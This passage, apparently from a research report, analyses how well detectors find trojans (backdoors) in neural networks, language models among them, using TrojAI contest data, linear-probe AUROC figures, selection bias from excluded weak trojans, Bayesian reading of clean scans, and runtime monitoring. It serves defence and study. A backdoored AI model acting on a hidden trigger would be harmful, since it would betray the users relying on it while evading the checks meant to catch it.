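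Another experiment on the April 2024 models suggests that ASR may not be the main cause. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations and predict whether an input has set off the trojan. The best probe for each trojan had a median AUROC of 0.993, and probes tended to score higher on trojans with a higher ASR, with a correlation of about 0.8. But most of this correlation came from how the test team had built the trojans. When the target text always followed the trigger directly in training, the average AUROC was 0.998. When it could appear anywhere after the trigger, the average was 0.865, and within this group the correlation with ASR was slightly negative. Yan and colleagues found that trojans are also often harder to detect when an attacker trains on the poisoned data more or less intensively than usual.

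### Networks that the contests left out

The weak trojans in these experiments were available only because contests had excluded them. TrojAI set a minimum attack success rate in several rounds, as the 2022 challenge did in its evasive track. The test team's unreleased networks include some that fell below the minimum, but also inaccurate and surplus ones, and more than half come from the March 2021 sentiment round. Their total therefore doesn't show how many trojans were too weak. NIST warns that these networks "should not be considered high quality".

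This selection probably makes the published scores too high as estimates for all trojans. AUROC is an average over trojaned networks, so a detector's overall score is the weighted average of its scores on strong and weak trojans. If 30% of an attacker's trojans are weak, a detector with an AUROC of 1.00 on strong trojans and 0.50 on weak ones, as in the worst case of the language model round, has an overall AUROC of 0.7 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 0.50, or 0.85. If the gap between strong and weak trojans is only 0.05, as in the question answering round, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 on strong trojans has an overall AUROC of 0.935.

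The test team's accuracy requirement also excluded clean networks that often misclassify, which are the ones most likely to cause false alarms. Real downloads include badly trained networks, so false alarms should be more common among downloads than in the test.

The bias can also go the other way. In the September 2022 image round, networks with more reliable triggers were harder to detect, so adding weak trojans might have raised the scores. The contests' filter is realistic for an attacker who gets only one chance, such as one who needs a camera to fail at a particular moment. It is least realistic when the attacker can try a trigger many times or when many users will encounter it.

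### What a clean result supports

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.90, and a network passes it at the threshold that flags 1% of clean networks. A clean network passes 99% of the time, and a trojaned one 70%. If half of such networks are trojaned, passing lowers the probability of a trojan only from 50% to 41%. If one in 1,000 is trojaned, passing lowers the probability from 1 in 1,000 to about 0.7 in 1,000. This second probability is low almost entirely because trojans are rare.

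Clearing a network requires a much lower threshold than rejecting one. At a threshold that wrongly flags half of all clean networks, the same detector would pass only 3.5% of trojaned ones. Passing would then lower the probability of a trojan from 50% to about 6.5%.

A scan can also miss a trojan because the model rarely outputs evidence of it. When Haselhorst and colleagues looked for memorised training data in their model with the Harry Potter trojan, only one of the 512 texts they sampled was related to the hidden behaviour, and that text, a question about a book title, would not itself have set off the trojan. At that rate, about 37% of 512-text samples would contain no related text.

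A clean result therefore means only that this detector, at this threshold, found no sign of the kinds of trojan on which its error rates were measured. To say more, a user would need those error rates for networks like the one in question. Setting a threshold that flags one clean network in 1,000 takes thousands of clean networks of the same type. An average AUROC would be less useful than the share of trojans caught at that threshold, listed by trigger type and including weak trojans.

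Information from outside the network can matter as much as a better detector. If a stranger has uploaded a network under a name that imitates a popular one, the user might put the chance of a trojan at one in ten. At that chance, 77% of the detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 3% when the chance was one in 1,000.

A second detector helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If two such detectors both flag a network, the probability of a trojan rises from one in 1,000 to about 48%, although both flag only 9% of trojaned networks. But detectors from different teams may fail on the same clean networks, as TrojAI's list of candidates suggests, which would remove much of the gain. A recovered trigger is a better check. The user can paste it into clean inputs, and can run the same search on comparable clean networks to see how often it finds a trigger as strong.

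No such evidence can rule out a trojan hidden cryptographically by its maker, so a user with much to lose would also monitor the network as it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that linear probes have detected when deliberately trojaned models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99, in some cases without any examples of the trigger. When triggers are rare, most alarms can still be false, as they can when scanning for rare trojaned networks. If one input in 100,000 contains the trigger, a monitor that flags 0.1% of ordinary inputs raises about 100 false alarms for every real one, even if it never misses a trigger.
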